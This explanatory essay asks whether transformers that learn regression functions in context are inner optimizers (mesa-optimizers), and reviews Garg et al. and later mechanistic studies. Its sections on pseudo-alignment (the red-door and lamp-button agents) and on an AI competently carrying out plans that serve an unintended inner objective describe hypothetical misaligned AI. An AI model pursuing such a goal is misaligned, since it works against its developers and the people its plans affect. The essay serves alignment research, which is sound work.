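# Garg et al.'s in-context function learning as evidence about inner optimizers

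## What an inner optimizer is and what would show that a model contains one

An inner optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself searches among options for those that score high on an objective it represents. The AI safety literature usually calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. People who study AI risk disagree about whether ordinary training produces inner optimizers, and both sides have cited experiments on small neural networks that predict the values of mathematical functions from examples. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained such networks in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Their work entered the dispute mostly through follow-ups, in which other researchers argued that similar networks carry out something like gradient descent while they process a single input. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's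 parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the error most steeply.

### In-context learning

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It receives a sequence of items, such as numbers or fragments of words, and represents each item as a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. The output of the last layer gives a prediction of the next item. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. Its computation depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

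A transformer can improve at a task when its prompt contains examples of the task, even though its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model should complete with "dog". But a large language model was trained on plenty of French, so the two word pairs may only indicate which familiar task to perform. Garg and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it was unclear how much large models learned new tasks from examples and how much they retrieved ones they had learned in training.

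To make the question precise, they defined in-context learning for a function class, a family of functions such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. A prompt P lists some inputs with the function's value at each, x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), and ends with a new input q. A model M learns the class in context, up to an error ε, if

E[ℓ(M(P), f(q))] ≤ ε

where ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference, and E is the average over randomly drawn functions and inputs. The definition mentions only prompts and answers. Any mechanism that gives accurate answers satisfies it.

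### The definition of an optimizer

Much of the dispute depends on the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning algorithm fits this definition because it compares possible plans against a goal. A training algorithm also fits, because it searches the possible settings of a network's weights for ones with low error.

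When a training algorithm produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the training process is called the base optimizer and the trained network the inner optimizer. The base objective is the error or reward that the training process uses to select among networks, and the inner objective is the criterion that the network uses to select among its own options. Programmers specify only the base objective, so the inner objective is whatever criterion training produced that gave good performance. The inner optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is the whole network in so far as it carries out a search, not a small agent hidden inside it.

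In "Risks from Learned Optimization", whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure" and not of its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did. The paper treats image classifiers the same way. Training has optimized them for low error, but they generally don't optimize anything themselves. The paper uses a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, in the trivial sense that it always behaves like a bottle cap.

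Hubinger gave a less trivial example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, and to observers it looked as if it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed that it had no coherent internal objective and relied on many heuristics that training had selected because they helped win games.

Hubinger rejected a behavioural definition, though it would be much easier to apply, because two models can give identical answers throughout training, one by search and the other by stored rules, and then diverge on unfamiliar inputs. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) contrasts a memorized book of chess openings with a much shorter program that finds the same moves by looking ahead. A record of the moves cannot show which of the two produced them until the game leaves the book, when only the program can still find a move.

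The structural definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that the tools for inspecting networks were too weak to classify most models. When the host of AXRP asked how often trained networks were inner optimizers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not. Critics later disputed whether the definition identifies the dangerous systems.

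### Why inner optimizers matter for alignment

One argument that training by default produces misaligned AI, meaning systems with unintended goals, starts from the fact that the base optimizer selects weights by the behaviour they produce. If the network is an inner optimizer, it selects that behaviour according to its inner objective. The base objective therefore affects the inner objective only indirectly, and training does not rule out any inner objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data.

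Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. They call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the inner objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in general. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. The delay between the press and the reward is a clue that the reward depends on the lamp, but training that selects on behaviour alone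 cannot use this clue to distinguish the two agents.

They conclude from such cases that most inner optimizers that do well in training would be pseudo-aligned, since many objectives fit the training data as well as the base objective does. The number of such objectives does not give a probability, because training does not pick among them at random. Which one it reaches depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger accepted this on AXRP, and added that researchers understood these biases poorly. The 2019 paper gives reasons why the biases might favour the wrong objectives, chiefly that a proxy can be simpler to represent and easier to pursue than the base objective. It uses human evolution as an illustration. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed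 toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would not have to work out anything. The paper describes its comparison of evolution with training as an analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

An inner optimizer would do harm by competently pursuing the wrong objective. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes an extreme case in which an AI simulates the consequences of many plans in far more detail than people can, then carries out the plan that scores highest on its inner objective.

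All of this supposes that training yields inner optimizers in the first place, and for that Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy calculation. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy, and that training has a total of T units of optimization to spend. It can spend c(x) of them on building a network that performs x units of search for itself in any situation it meets, and spread the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives

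(T − c(x))/N + x

units in all. More internal search pays for itself as long as one further unit of it costs less than N, so the more varied the environment, the more search the network should do. The authors stress that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Prompts that each contain a new function do resemble its varied environment, though, since no stored answer serves them all and the network must do some work when it meets the examples. That work need not be search. A fixed formula would also adapt to every new function.

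The transformer's design also rules out long searches within one forward pass, though not short ones. As NicholasKees and janus observe, information moves only upward through the layers, which strictly limits the number of successive steps in a prediction. Layers normally share no weights, so the model must learn a subroutine separately in each layer where a search uses it. A language model can gain more passes by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but the function-learning experiments concern a single pass.

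### Four claims

Between the observation that a model learns from examples and the conclusion that it is a misaligned inner optimizer lie four separate claims:

1. Training can produce a model that learns from its prompt.
2. The model does so by an iterative optimization procedure, one that improves a provisional solution in repeated steps.
3. The procedure serves an explicitly represented, retargetable objective.
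4. That objective concerns the world and departs from the training objective.

For a model that learns in context, each claim adds to the one before it. But a network that planned its way through mazes might have an objective of the kind in claims 3 and 4 without learning anything from examples, so a negative result on function learning would not rule out inner optimizers elsewhere.

Behaviour is enough to establish claim 1. An experimenter freezes the weights, tests the model on new functions, and checks whether its error falls as it sees more examples. People were confused about how much more such a result proves even before the work on linear functions. Hubinger and colleagues had named meta-learning, the training of models that can learn, as the existing research closest to producing inner optimizers, and Garg and colleagues describe their own training as an instance of it. A LessWrong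 discussion, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, covers an earlier case. Researchers at DeepMind had used rewards to train a network on a series of related tasks and found that its performance kept improving after they fixed its weights. Some readers took this as evidence that inner optimizers were likely.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from elementary theory. The tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent has to discover which of several choices gives the highest reward, and any good policy must depend on the rewards received so far. Hubinger agreed that the finding was no new evidence for inner optimizers, because it did not reveal the network's internal structure. Another participant suggested that a crude rule might be enough: usually repeat the choice that has recently given the highest reward, and occasionally pick at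 random. Others replied that the network's internal activity pointed to something more elaborate, which is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the mechanism.

Claim 2 is about mechanism, and linear functions show why accuracy cannot settle it. Suppose the examples come from a linear function with unknown weights w. The least-squares solution is the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples (if several tie, the one with the smallest weights). Gradient descent reaches it by starting from w = 0 and taking many small steps. Matrix algebra reaches the same w directly, using a formula that involves no provisional answers. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on johnswentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), called the matrix method a powerful heuristic rather than search proper, which for Sourbut involves weighing proposals. A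 model whose predictions match least squares might be using either method. To support claim 2, a researcher would want to find provisional solutions inside the network that improve from layer to layer, and to show that altering them changes the final prediction as the procedure implies. Accuracy also leaves the mechanism open in large language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 reported benchmark results for learning from a few examples but described no mechanism, as the essay *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out.

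An objective is retargetable, in the sense of claim 3, if one could replace it with another without otherwise changing the search process. johnswentworth describes general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. NicholasKees and janus cite A*, a route-finding algorithm whose target is a coordinate. The same algorithm can find a route to a different place if one changes the coordinate. A network could carry out gradient descent without having a retargetable objective, if training had built the arithmetic for one particular error measure into its weights. Retargetability is a stricter condition than the 2019 definition, which requires only that the objective be explicitly represented. The stricter condition is useful in the dispute because a search process that accepts many goals is the kind that could end up serving an unintended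 one. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers locate the objective inside the network, change it, and see whether the model competently pursues the new one.

Locating the objective is the hard part. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagined a badly written program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read only the names would get its objective backwards. Real networks have no such names. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a feature off a network's internal activity. NicholasKees and janus worry that a probe that seems to detect the safety of the king in chess may be responding to the number of pieces on the board. The essay *searching for searching for search* describes the hope that researchers might find a network's search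 process and then determine which goal drives it. Its author came to think the project was so conceptually fraught that it might not be worth pursuing.

Claim 4 has two parts, that the model's objective concerns the world and that it departs from the training objective. An objective concerns the world, or is "consequentialist" in the literature's term, if it grades outputs by their effects there. Squared error on the examples in a prompt is not consequentialist, because it only compares numbers and no event outside the prompt changes the score. Behaviour can again provide evidence for the second part if the experimenter chooses inputs on which the two objectives call for different outputs, as in the blue doors example. Poor results on such inputs are not sufficient. An agent that goes straight to the red object in the new maze has shown skill and a different goal, whereas one that wanders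 about lost has shown only a lack of skill. Hubinger told AXRP in 2021 that the two kinds of failure were not yet fully distinct, since models in unfamiliar conditions often just performed badly.

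## Evidence from the behaviour of transformers trained on regression

Garg and colleagues showed that training can produce a model that learns from its prompt, which is claim 1. Their experiments give only indirect evidence of how the model learns, because they measured its answers, not its internal activity.

### Training on linear functions

To make a prompt, Garg et al. drew a weight vector w of 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. This vector defines the linear function f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each of the 20 numbers in an input vector x by its weight and adds up the results. They also drew the input vectors from a Gaussian and computed f(x) for each. The transformer receives the alternating inputs and values as vectors of numbers, so the task involves no text.

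At each input, the model M predicts the function's value from everything that came before. The training loss averages the squared error over all of these predictions:

(1/(k+1)) Σᵢ (M(Pⁱ) − f(xᵢ₊₁))², for i from 0 to k

where Pⁱ contains the first i examples and the next input. With k = 40, a single prompt trains the model to predict from no examples, from one, and so on up to 40.

The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, though the conference version of the paper gives 22.4 million for the same architecture. Training started from random weights and ran for 500,000 steps of 64 new prompts each, covering about 32 million functions. To speed up training, the first prompts had only five nonzero input coordinates and 11 examples, and both numbers rose gradually. The loss did not specify a method for estimating w.

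Garg et al. then froze the transformer's weights and tested it on new linear functions. They divided the squared error by 20, so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Each function has 20 weights, which 20 examples are just enough to determine, so least squares has an error of 0 with 20 or more examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. With fewer than 20 examples, even least squares makes errors, and the transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares. Simpler methods, such as averaging the values at the three nearest inputs, did far worse.

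### The argument against memorization

Memorization of the training data is unlikely to explain the model's accuracy. The inputs of a 40-example prompt amount to 800 random numbers, so no training prompt is likely to come close to a test prompt. Storing the training functions and looking up one that fits the examples would also be too inaccurate. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best possible lookup, which picks the closest of 32 million random weight vectors to a new one, would leave an average error of about 0.2, more than 200 times the model's error. They also trained a model on only 10,000 weight vectors, with fresh inputs in every prompt. The closest stored vector would then leave an error of about 0.5, yet this model did almost as well as the original on new functions.

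These calculations rule out choosing a single stored function but not combining several, because any 20 linearly independent stored vectors can be combined to make any w. But finding the right coefficients from the examples is itself a regression problem, so a model that did this would still be learning from its prompt.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Garg and colleagues next gave the model prompts unlike those in training. In one test, every example input had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, and the query almost always had a different one. The error was 0.004 at 40 examples, which is evidence against the model using any method that relies on examples near the query. When they added noise to the function values, the model's error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples, where both errors peaked.

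Other changes hurt the model's accuracy more. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others (skewed covariance), the model matched least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error stopped falling. It also did badly when the inputs were much larger or smaller than usual. The table gives its error at 40 examples after Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant.

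| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Such scaling does not affect exact least squares. If every input triples, so does every function value, and the same w still fits. The model therefore computes only an approximation to least squares that is close for inputs of about the usual size.

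The difference between the two columns is roughly what a few steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size would produce. Scaling the weights only scales the solution at each step by the same factor. Tripling the inputs makes the error surface nine times as curved, so the same step size overshoots, and shrinking the inputs to a third makes the surface so flat that the steps don't get far enough. But other approximations tuned to inputs of the usual size could fail in the same way, so the pattern does not distinguish gradient descent from them. Larger models did better on most of the unfamiliar prompts, but Garg and colleagues found no clear trend with model size when the inputs were scaled.

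### Harder function classes

Garg et al. also trained models on three other classes of function, all with 20 inputs. The first was sparse linear functions, in which only three of the 20 weights are nonzero. Knowing this makes it possible to learn the function from fewer examples than least squares needs. The standard method is Lasso, which penalizes large weights in a way that drives most of them to zero. The transformer's error was 0.58 at five examples and 0.09 at ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso.

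The second class was decision trees that check the signs of four inputs in turn and return a number that depends on those signs. Given 100 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples.

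The third class was small neural networks with two layers and 100 hidden units. The transformer and a network trained on the examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, both reached an error of 0.17 at 100 examples. The same transformer could also learn linear functions, which were not in its training data, at about the same rate as a network trained with Adam. But the transformer must use a much shorter computation, because the comparison network took 5,000 steps of Adam and a transformer with 12 layers cannot perform 5,000 successive steps. The similar results therefore do not establish that it runs gradient descent internally.

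In their closing discussion, Garg and colleagues write that their models encode learning algorithms, and they recommend looking inside the models to find out which ones. In the main text, they make no claim about inner optimizers.

### Why a good model must match least squares

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) explains the close match between a model's answers and least squares using only the training loss and the training data. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model carries out a least-squares procedure.

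Suppose that a prompt P leaves several functions possible, and the model answers m for the query q. Its expected squared error is

E[(m − f(q))² | P] = (m − E[f(q) | P])² + Var(f(q) | P)

The second term is the uncertainty about f(q) that remains given the examples, and the model cannot change it. The model can make the first term zero by predicting E[f(q) | P], the average value at q over all functions consistent with the examples, weighted by how likely each was in training. A model that always makes this prediction is called the Bayesian predictor, and no model can have a lower expected loss.

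For noiseless linear functions with Gaussian weights, the examples determine the part of w that lies in the directions of the inputs so far. The rest of w is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The average of the possible w therefore fits every example and has no component in the other directions, which makes it the smallest w that fits, the least-squares solution. Any model that minimizes the training loss well will match least squares at every number of examples, whatever it computes inside, so the close match that Garg and colleagues found shows only that training succeeded.

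Panwar and colleagues also checked whether transformers follow the Bayesian predictor where it differs from plain least squares. In one experiment the functions had ten weights, and the first weight was 3 in half of the prompts and −3 in the other half. They collected the model's answers to 20 test inputs and solved for the weights it was using. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian average for every number of examples. Panwar and colleagues point out that the model does not need a separate first step to identify the kind of function, because the average shifts towards the right kind as examples accumulate.

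The Bayesian account is compatible with gradient descent. Panwar and colleagues suggest that a small transformer may resemble gradient descent because this is the best approximation to the Bayesian predictor that a model of its size can implement. They treated their models as black boxes, so they could not test the idea. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that a transformer's answers resemble different algorithms depending on the size of the model and the noise in the data. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer built by hand to output the least-squares estimate directly, without gradient descent. When the researchers trained networks of the same design, they found signs that different training runs had arrived at different solvers. They call the experimental evidence that training produces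 gradient descent "still unclear".

### The number of functions seen in training

The Bayesian predictor depends on which functions were possible in training. Garg and colleagues usually drew new functions at every step, so any weight vector was possible. If training instead reuses a fixed set of functions, the predictor with the lowest training loss assigns probability only to those functions and does badly on new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this difference to test which predictor a transformer learns.

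They trained transformers on noisy linear functions of eight inputs and varied the number of weight vectors in the training set. The best predictor for the training set takes a weighted average of the stored vectors, with weight vector wᵢ counting in proportion to

exp(−(total squared error of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for new functions is ridge regression, a form of least squares that also penalizes large weights. With up to about 64 vectors in the training set, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and failed on new functions. With more vectors they moved towards ridge regression. Between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (roughly 16,000 and 33,000) there was a threshold. Below it, further training on the same vectors brought a model closer to the weighted average. Above it, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression.

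A model above the threshold had a slightly higher training loss than the weighted average would have, but it could learn functions it had never seen. Training loss alone does not explain this. The threshold also rose with more layers and fell with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. So the outcome depended on the inductive biases of the model and training method, as Hubinger and colleagues expected of inner objectives. The difference here was in the range of functions the model could learn, and the experiment gives no sign that the model had an objective of its own.

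Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the effect of diversity in linear regression and two other tasks. They also reproduced what Panwar and colleagues had called forgetting, in which a model trained on an intermediate number of functions first learns to handle new functions and then, as training continues, goes back to relying on the stored ones. They explain both effects by treating the model's answer as a mixture of the two predictions, in proportions that depend on how well each fits the training data and how complex each is. After fitting three free parameters, they could predict the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without access to the weights. If a model's answers are that predictable from the training data, they are limited evidence of how it computes them.

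### Failures outside the training range

A model's answers are more informative where the training loss does not determine them. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 transformers on the simplest case, f(x) = ax + b with a single input. Many of the models had almost no error when a and b came from the training distribution, so the researchers also tested them on wider distributions. At three times the training spread, a 12-layer model had a squared error of 0.3, about 2% of the error from always answering zero. This agrees with the small rise that Garg and colleagues saw when they tripled the weights. At ten times the spread, the model's error was 73.5, or 37% of the error from always answering zero. Averaging the three nearest examples at that spread gave an error of 4.

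Much of the failure came from limits on the size of the model's answers. One model was trained with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so the largest function value it could have seen was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed flat. A wider training range raised the limit but made the model less precise on small values. Naim and colleagues concluded that their models do not perform linear regression, since a model that had worked out a and b would have continued the line.

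The model might still work out a and b but be unable to output large numbers. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested this possibility in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, using polynomials of degree one to six. A standard transformer rescales its internal activity to a roughly fixed size just before it produces the answer, and they proved that this step limits how large its predictions can be. A model they trained without the step had no such limit and was accurate within the training range, but its error still grew sharply when the coefficients were larger than in training. They attribute part of the remaining error to attention, which can concentrate on a few of the examples.

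Increasing the coefficients does not change the inputs, so least squares and gradient descent would both give proportionally larger answers. The models' failure to do this is good evidence that they do not implement either method in a general form. It is weaker evidence about what they do within the training range, where a network could closely approximate one of these methods without learning to apply it outside that range.

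### Pretrained language models

All of these transformers were trained only on regression. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary language models on the same task. They wrote 50 examples into a prompt as text, with the inputs rounded to two decimal places, and asked for the next output. On linear functions in which only one of three inputs mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests, a standard statistical method. The language models also did well on several nonlinear formulas, including some that the researchers invented so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, but struggled with functions generated by random neural networks. Garg and colleagues' transformers had learned functions of this kind after training on them.

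These results extend claim 1 to models not trained specifically for regression. They reveal less about the method than the small experiments do, because the training data of commercial language models are not public, so nobody can work out what the corresponding Bayesian predictor would output. The models' own accounts are not reliable evidence of the method either, since Vacareanu and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes did not match the predicted numbers.

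## Evidence from the weights and internal computations of small transformers

Researchers had to look inside the networks to test claim 2, that a model learns from its prompt by improving a provisional solution in repeated steps. Some first chose weights by hand so that a transformer carries out a known algorithm. This proves that a transformer can run the algorithm, but not that training would find it. To show that training does find it, researchers have to recognize the algorithm in a trained model's weights. Often they can only infer it from how closely the algorithm's outputs match the model's.

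### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. The paper first appeared in December 2022, four months after Garg and colleagues' work.

Suppose that a prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query q. The squared error of a linear function with weights w is

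L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w with

w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, each term of the sum is just −yᵢxᵢ. With s standing for η/N, the new weights are s Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is

s Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

An attention layer computes a sum of nearly the same form. It derives a key and a value from each position in the sequence, and a query from the position it is updating. It then sums the values, weighting each by the dot product of its key with the query. A standard transformer first applies softmax, which turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to one. Linear self-attention omits this step, so its output is Σᵢ valueᵢ (keyᵢ·query). If the keys are xᵢ, the values are yᵢ and the query is q, multiplying this output by s gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

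Each further step of gradient descent requires another layer. The first layer makes a prediction for each example's xᵢ, as it does for the query, and subtracts it from yᵢ. The next layer takes a gradient step on these residuals, and the sum of the two predictions equals the prediction after two steps of gradient descent. The network does not need to represent w, because each layer changes the data rather than the weights of a linear function.

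For example, let the true weights be (2, −1) and the query (0, 1), so that the right answer is −1. With the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 and s = 1, one step predicts 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, which is exactly right. But this depends on the two inputs being perpendicular. If the second example is (1, 1) → 1 instead, repeated steps with s = 1 overshoot further and further. With s = 0.5 they converge, but slowly:

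| Step | Weights w | Remainders of the two values | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5, −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.75, −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | (1.5, −0.125) | 0.5, −0.375 | −0.125 |
| 4 | (1.5625, −0.3125) | 0.4375, −0.25 | −0.3125 |

The prediction takes about 24 steps to come within 0.01 of −1. At one step per layer, a network would need about 24 layers for a problem with two inputs and two examples, so an accurate network must either be deep or use a better method.

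### What a single trained layer learned

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples in each prompt. They compared it with a layer whose weights they set by the construction above, using the step size that gave the lowest error. On 10,000 new functions, the two layers had the same average error and made nearly the same predictions. The layers' sensitivities, meaning how fast the prediction changes with each coordinate of the query, also agreed almost perfectly. For a linear layer, the sensitivities are the weights w that the layer has in effect estimated.

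The two layers might still have worked differently, so the researchers compared their weights. After correcting for an arbitrary scaling factor, they found that the trained matrices visibly matched the construction. They also averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same error as the originals. Matching weights are stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the weights determine what the layer does on every possible prompt, while outputs can be compared only on the prompts tested. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent outside its training conditions. On larger inputs, its error rose in step with the construction's. When the researchers applied each layer 50 times, scaling every update by 0.75, both kept reducing the error at the same rate.

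So training does produce the gradient step, but only in a narrow case. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that one gradient step is the best update such a limited layer can make, so there would be little else for training to produce. A single step also falls short of claim 2, since the layer has no earlier answer to improve on. The formula s Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·q) also describes kernel smoothing, which adds up the known values, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that kernel smoothing is too limited a description of networks in which several layers refine the answer in turn.

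### Deeper models and GD++

Deeper linear models made smaller errors than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. Let S be the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how the inputs vary and overlap. In each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x, including the query, with

x − γSx

where γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that a single step size suits every direction better.

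In the slow example above, γ = 0.25 turns the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0.5, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which are perpendicular. It turns the query into (−0.25, 0.75). One gradient step with s = 3.2 then predicts 3.2 × (2 × (−0.3125) + 1 × 0.3125) = −1. Two layers can therefore give the exact answer, one to transform the inputs and one to take the step. These values of γ and s suit this prompt, but a trained network has to use the same values for every prompt, so it can only even out the directions approximately.

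The evidence for GD++ is strongest for a network that applies one layer twice. Its predictions matched those of GD++, and averaging its weights with the constructed weights again left the error unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues also measured γ from the weights of such networks. It fell from 0.179 with ten examples per prompt to 0.029 with 100, and both values were close to those their analysis predicted would work best.

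For a network with five different layers, von Oswald et al. had to tune a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions of GD++ and the trained network then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging their weights increased the error. They put this down to scaling factors that interact across layers, which their correction did not handle. The claim that this network implements GD++ is therefore inferred from how closely the predictions match.

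Standard transformers matched gradient descent less closely. One softmax layer with a single attention head (one set of keys, values and queries) could not equal a gradient step. A layer with two heads came much closer because, as the weights showed, unwanted terms in the two heads had nearly opposite values and cancelled, leaving something close to linear attention. Its error was still higher than that of gradient descent. Layer normalization, which standard transformers use to rescale internal activity, also weakened the match.

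The construction also assumes that each input shares a position with its value, whereas Garg and colleagues put inputs and values at alternating positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the alternating format and found that it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's error fell to that of one gradient step, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring position. They concluded that the first layer copies each value into the same position as its input and the second layer takes the gradient step.

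### Probing a standard transformer

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, appeared a month earlier and looked for the algorithm in transformers with softmax attention. It first proved that a transformer can implement both a gradient step on one example and a formula that updates the exact ridge regression solution one example at a time. Both constructions chain together operations that a transformer layer can perform, namely copying, multiplying, dividing and adding parts of its internal vectors.

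Akyürek and colleagues also compared these methods with the outputs of trained models of different depths. On functions of eight inputs, one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. These comparisons use only the models' outputs, and the Bayesian account already predicts a match with least squares for the deepest models.

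Probes give more direct evidence. Akyürek and colleagues used them to look inside the model for the vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and the least-squares weights. The vector became readable at about layer 7 and the weights at about layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would need them. Probes did much worse on a control model trained with the same weights in every prompt, which therefore didn't need to infer them from the examples.

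The vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ gives the first gradient step from zero, but it also appears in the matrix formula for least squares, so finding it in a layer doesn't show which method the model uses. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas linear probes would suffice for the constructions. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not whether later layers use it. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

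### Gradient descent or a faster method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues argued that gradient descent is too slow to explain what standard transformers do. They trained a 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues had, then froze it and fitted a new output stage to each layer to get a prediction from every layer. The predictions improved with depth. For each layer, they then looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that gave errors most similar to the layer's.

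Iterative Newton's method gave a close match. This is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. When S has an inverse, the least-squares weights are S⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Newton's method starts with a rough estimate M of S⁻¹ and repeatedly replaces it with 2M − MSM. The error of the estimate is I − MS, where I is the identity matrix, and each step squares it:

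I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)²

Newton's method squares the error at each step, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, whereas gradient descent multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on inputs whose variance was 100 times greater in half of the directions than in the other half, with new directions in every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs. The transformer did about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method, as it had on ordinary inputs. Garg and colleagues' model, which had not seen skewed inputs in training, had failed on them.

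This is good evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer. The evidence for Newton's method is weaker, because it rests on a fit and another fast method, BFGS, followed the same trend. Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method". They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers and a modified form of attention can run k Newton steps. But this construction takes one step per layer, while the trained model appeared to take three, so the proof does not show how the trained model works.

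GD++ is also closer to Newton's method than its name suggests. Plain gradient descent raises the highest power of S in the prediction by one at each step, while a Newton step roughly doubles it. GD++ roughly triples it, because transforming the inputs replaces S with (I − γS)S(I − γS). Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent with second-order speed. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices and extracted a single update rule from the weights. They proved that this rule has second-order convergence when the model can use all the data at once. This is evidence from the weights that training linear transformers finds a fast iterative method. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025)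 cautions that it is unclear whether such findings carry over to standard transformers.

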